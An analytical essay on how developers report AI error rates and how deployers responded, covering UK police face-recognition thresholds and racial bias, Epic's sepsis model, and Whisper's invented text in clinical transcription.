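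British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs with software from the German developer Cognitec. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, bought the software and commissioned an independent test of it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results at five thresholds when the laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images.

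| Threshold | Found the right person, when in the database | Returned a false match, when not in the database | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

This format is the most useful of those in these cases. It gives both kinds of error, separately for different groups, at each setting a police force might choose. A force can see that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose 7 in every 100 true matches and remove nearly all the false ones. The main omission is a margin of error beside each rate. The test used many photographs of only 401 people, so even for the 0.0% at the top, the true rate could be several in a thousand.

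The police had the main findings long before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

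The test results changed what the police did, but only until the change became inconvenient. The forces' complaint may have been reasonable. In the laboratory's test, even moving from the lowest threshold to the highest lost only about 8 in 100 true matches. When the police raised the threshold, three-quarters of the searches that used to return something returned nothing. Either most of the lost leads were false, or the software finds far fewer true matches in real images than it did in the test, where the photographs were generally good. The police could have investigated this by running searches at both settings on a few hundred solved cases, in which they knew who the person was. Wilding and Boffey do not mention any such test.

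The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances to find a similar-looking stranger. If each additional photograph carried the same risk, a false match rate of 0.1% in the test would become about 10%. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing thresholds, but they don't reliably predict how many false matches the police will get.

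When the government published the results in December 2025, it reported one kind of error more precisely than the other. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the threshold police use, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. It gives no such figure for false matches, and says only that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs would not disclose the threshold, but a reader can estimate it from the laboratory's table. A true-match rate of over 99% suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the test produced false matches in at least 2.7% of searches overall and about 10% of those for Black women.

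Other public bodies also learned of the results late. According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and its ministers heard about the bias that October. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found out only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office.

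The Home Office argues that a match is only a lead, and that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at it before anyone acts. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells such software, summarises the findings of a later inspection by the police inspectorate. British police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and forces did not always keep records of their searches, so nobody can calculate how often a match was right.

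The government has bought a replacement algorithm, which the Home Office says the police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. A newer version of the old software might also have helped. Police were using version 5.5 when Cognitec was already on 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

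### Why a force might prefer more false matches

The cost-loss model can explain the reversal without assuming that anyone misunderstood the figures. Suppose a force spends £20 on checking each possible match, and a correct match is worth £500 to an investigation. The force gains on average from checking any match that has more than a 4% chance of being right. Suppose also that each false match the force checks costs the person in the photograph an average of £100 in lost time, distress or worse. With that cost included, a match is worth checking only if it has more than a 20% chance of being right.

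These amounts are invented, but the two thresholds will differ whenever someone outside the organisation pays for its errors. Even with perfect information about its software, a force that considered only its own costs would choose the lower threshold. Better error figures would help it find that threshold more precisely. To move the force towards the higher threshold, someone would have to set a minimum or make it bear the other costs, for example through compensation.

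### The Epic sepsis model

Epic supplies record systems to many American hospitals. Its sepsis model gives each patient a score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems, and told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

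In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model produced alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

The developer's figure therefore did not hold locally, but its format was also a problem. An AUC does not show how many alerts staff will receive or how many will be false. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the stays in Michigan. If the AUC there had been 0.80, as Epic's figures implied, and the model had raised false alarms for the same share of patients without sepsis, about 80% of the alerts would still have been false. This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve in patients with sepsis and in those without it. A hospital could have foreseen most of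 the false alarms before installing the model if Epic had published sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory did for face recognition.

Epic's measure of success was also too lenient. Its model could use a doctor's order for antibiotics, which often means that the doctor already suspects an infection. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined how the model's performance depended on when it made its predictions. For predictions made throughout the hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, hardly better than chance, for those made before doctors ordered a blood culture. A deployer that wants early warnings needs the error rate for the hours before staff notice the problem.

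Michigan's hospital had paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before Wong and colleagues published their results, because staff were receiving too many. In the first weeks of the pandemic, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The hospital's nurses noticed the volume of alerts immediately, but the missed cases were harder to see because a patient whose sepsis the model misses looks to staff like any other patient with sepsis.

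Epic at first disputed the Michigan results, partly because the researchers had defined sepsis differently. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it.

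A model with many false alarms can still be useful if staff handle the alerts well. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to two groups, and doctors and pharmacists received alerts from Epic's model for only one group. Patients in that group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other. A hospital that rejected the model because of its AUC alone would have missed this benefit, though the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of involving the pharmacists.

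### Whisper in the consulting room

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. Anyone could download it and build it into a product. Its model card warned that the output might include text that nobody had spoken, and recommended against using Whisper where errors could have serious consequences. The card gave no figure for how often the model invented text.

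OpenAI reported Whisper's accuracy mainly as a word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. This measure counts all errors equally. In a 1,500-word consultation, 15 small slips such as "a" for "the" would add one percentage point to the rate, as would an invented 15-word sentence about a drug the patient has never taken.

In a 2024 paper, Koenecke and colleagues measured invented text separately. They ran Whisper on 13,140 short clips of speech, some from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about someone. Whisper invented text more often when the recording contained long pauses, which are common in the speech of people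 with aphasia.

The one per cent figure is a rate per clip. If a medical visit consisted of 50 such clips and the errors were independent, 39% of visit transcripts would contain invented text. The share might be higher for visits with older or unwell patients who speak slowly.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, and estimated that clinicians had used the tool for 7 million visits. It said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. Doctors had to approve each note, but they could check a doubtful sentence only against their memory of the visit, because the tool deleted the original recording for what Nabla called data safety reasons.

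The published evidence doesn't show how often invented text reached patients' records through Nabla's tool, or whether it harmed anyone. Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper itself, and Nabla's changes to it could have made the problem better or worse. A hospital should have asked Nabla to measure how often Nabla's own tool invented text when transcribing recordings of real visits.

OpenAI's warning was clear but gave deployers little information they could use. Penda's clinics, hospitals and most other medical settings are high-risk, so a company that wants to sell to them must either abandon the product or decide that the warning does not apply. If OpenAI had published how often the model invents text and which recordings make the problem worse, Nabla could have tried to improve on that rate and hospitals could have used it to make comparisons. Nabla would still have had a commercial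 reason to go ahead, because doctors badly want to spend less time typing.

### Which errors deployers acted on

The cases differ in who paid for the errors and in how easily the deployer could notice them.

| Error | Who mainly paid for it | Would the deployer notice? | What the deployer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turnitin flags a student's own work | The student, and the university that has to settle the dispute | Often, because students object | Vanderbilt switched the detector off |
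| Epic's model raises a false alarm | Nurses and doctors | Immediately | Michigan's hospital paused the alerts |
| Epic's model misses sepsis | The patient | Rarely | Nothing, until researchers looked |
| Police software returns a false match | The person in the photograph | Only if officers check carefully | Police chiefs reversed the stricter threshold |
| Whisper invents a sentence | The patient | Rarely, without the recording | Clinics kept using the tool |

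Deployers acted on errors that took up their own staff's time or caused them trouble, and did much less about errors that affected other people and were hard to see. The format of the figure seems to have mattered less. Vanderbilt had a single percentage and acted on it, while the police had detailed results and went back to the old setting. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the deployers also differed in how much they valued the tool. Vanderbilt could do without its detector, but police forces considered face recognition important for finding suspects.

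A developer can make errors easier to notice, even though it can't change who is harmed by them. Nabla could have kept each recording until the doctor had signed the note, and linked each sentence of the note to the matching audio. Epic could have sent each hospital a monthly list of patients who developed sepsis without an alert. Face recognition software could require police officers to record whether each possible match turned out to be right, which would give the police force its own error rate within a few months.

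Developers can also build a recommendation into the product so that a deployer must deliberately choose to depart from it. This works best when the developer runs the service, as Amazon did, and can see which settings customers use. OpenAI had no such control over downloaded copies of Whisper. In that situation the purchaser has more influence than the developer, because a hospital can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier provides an error rate for its finished product.
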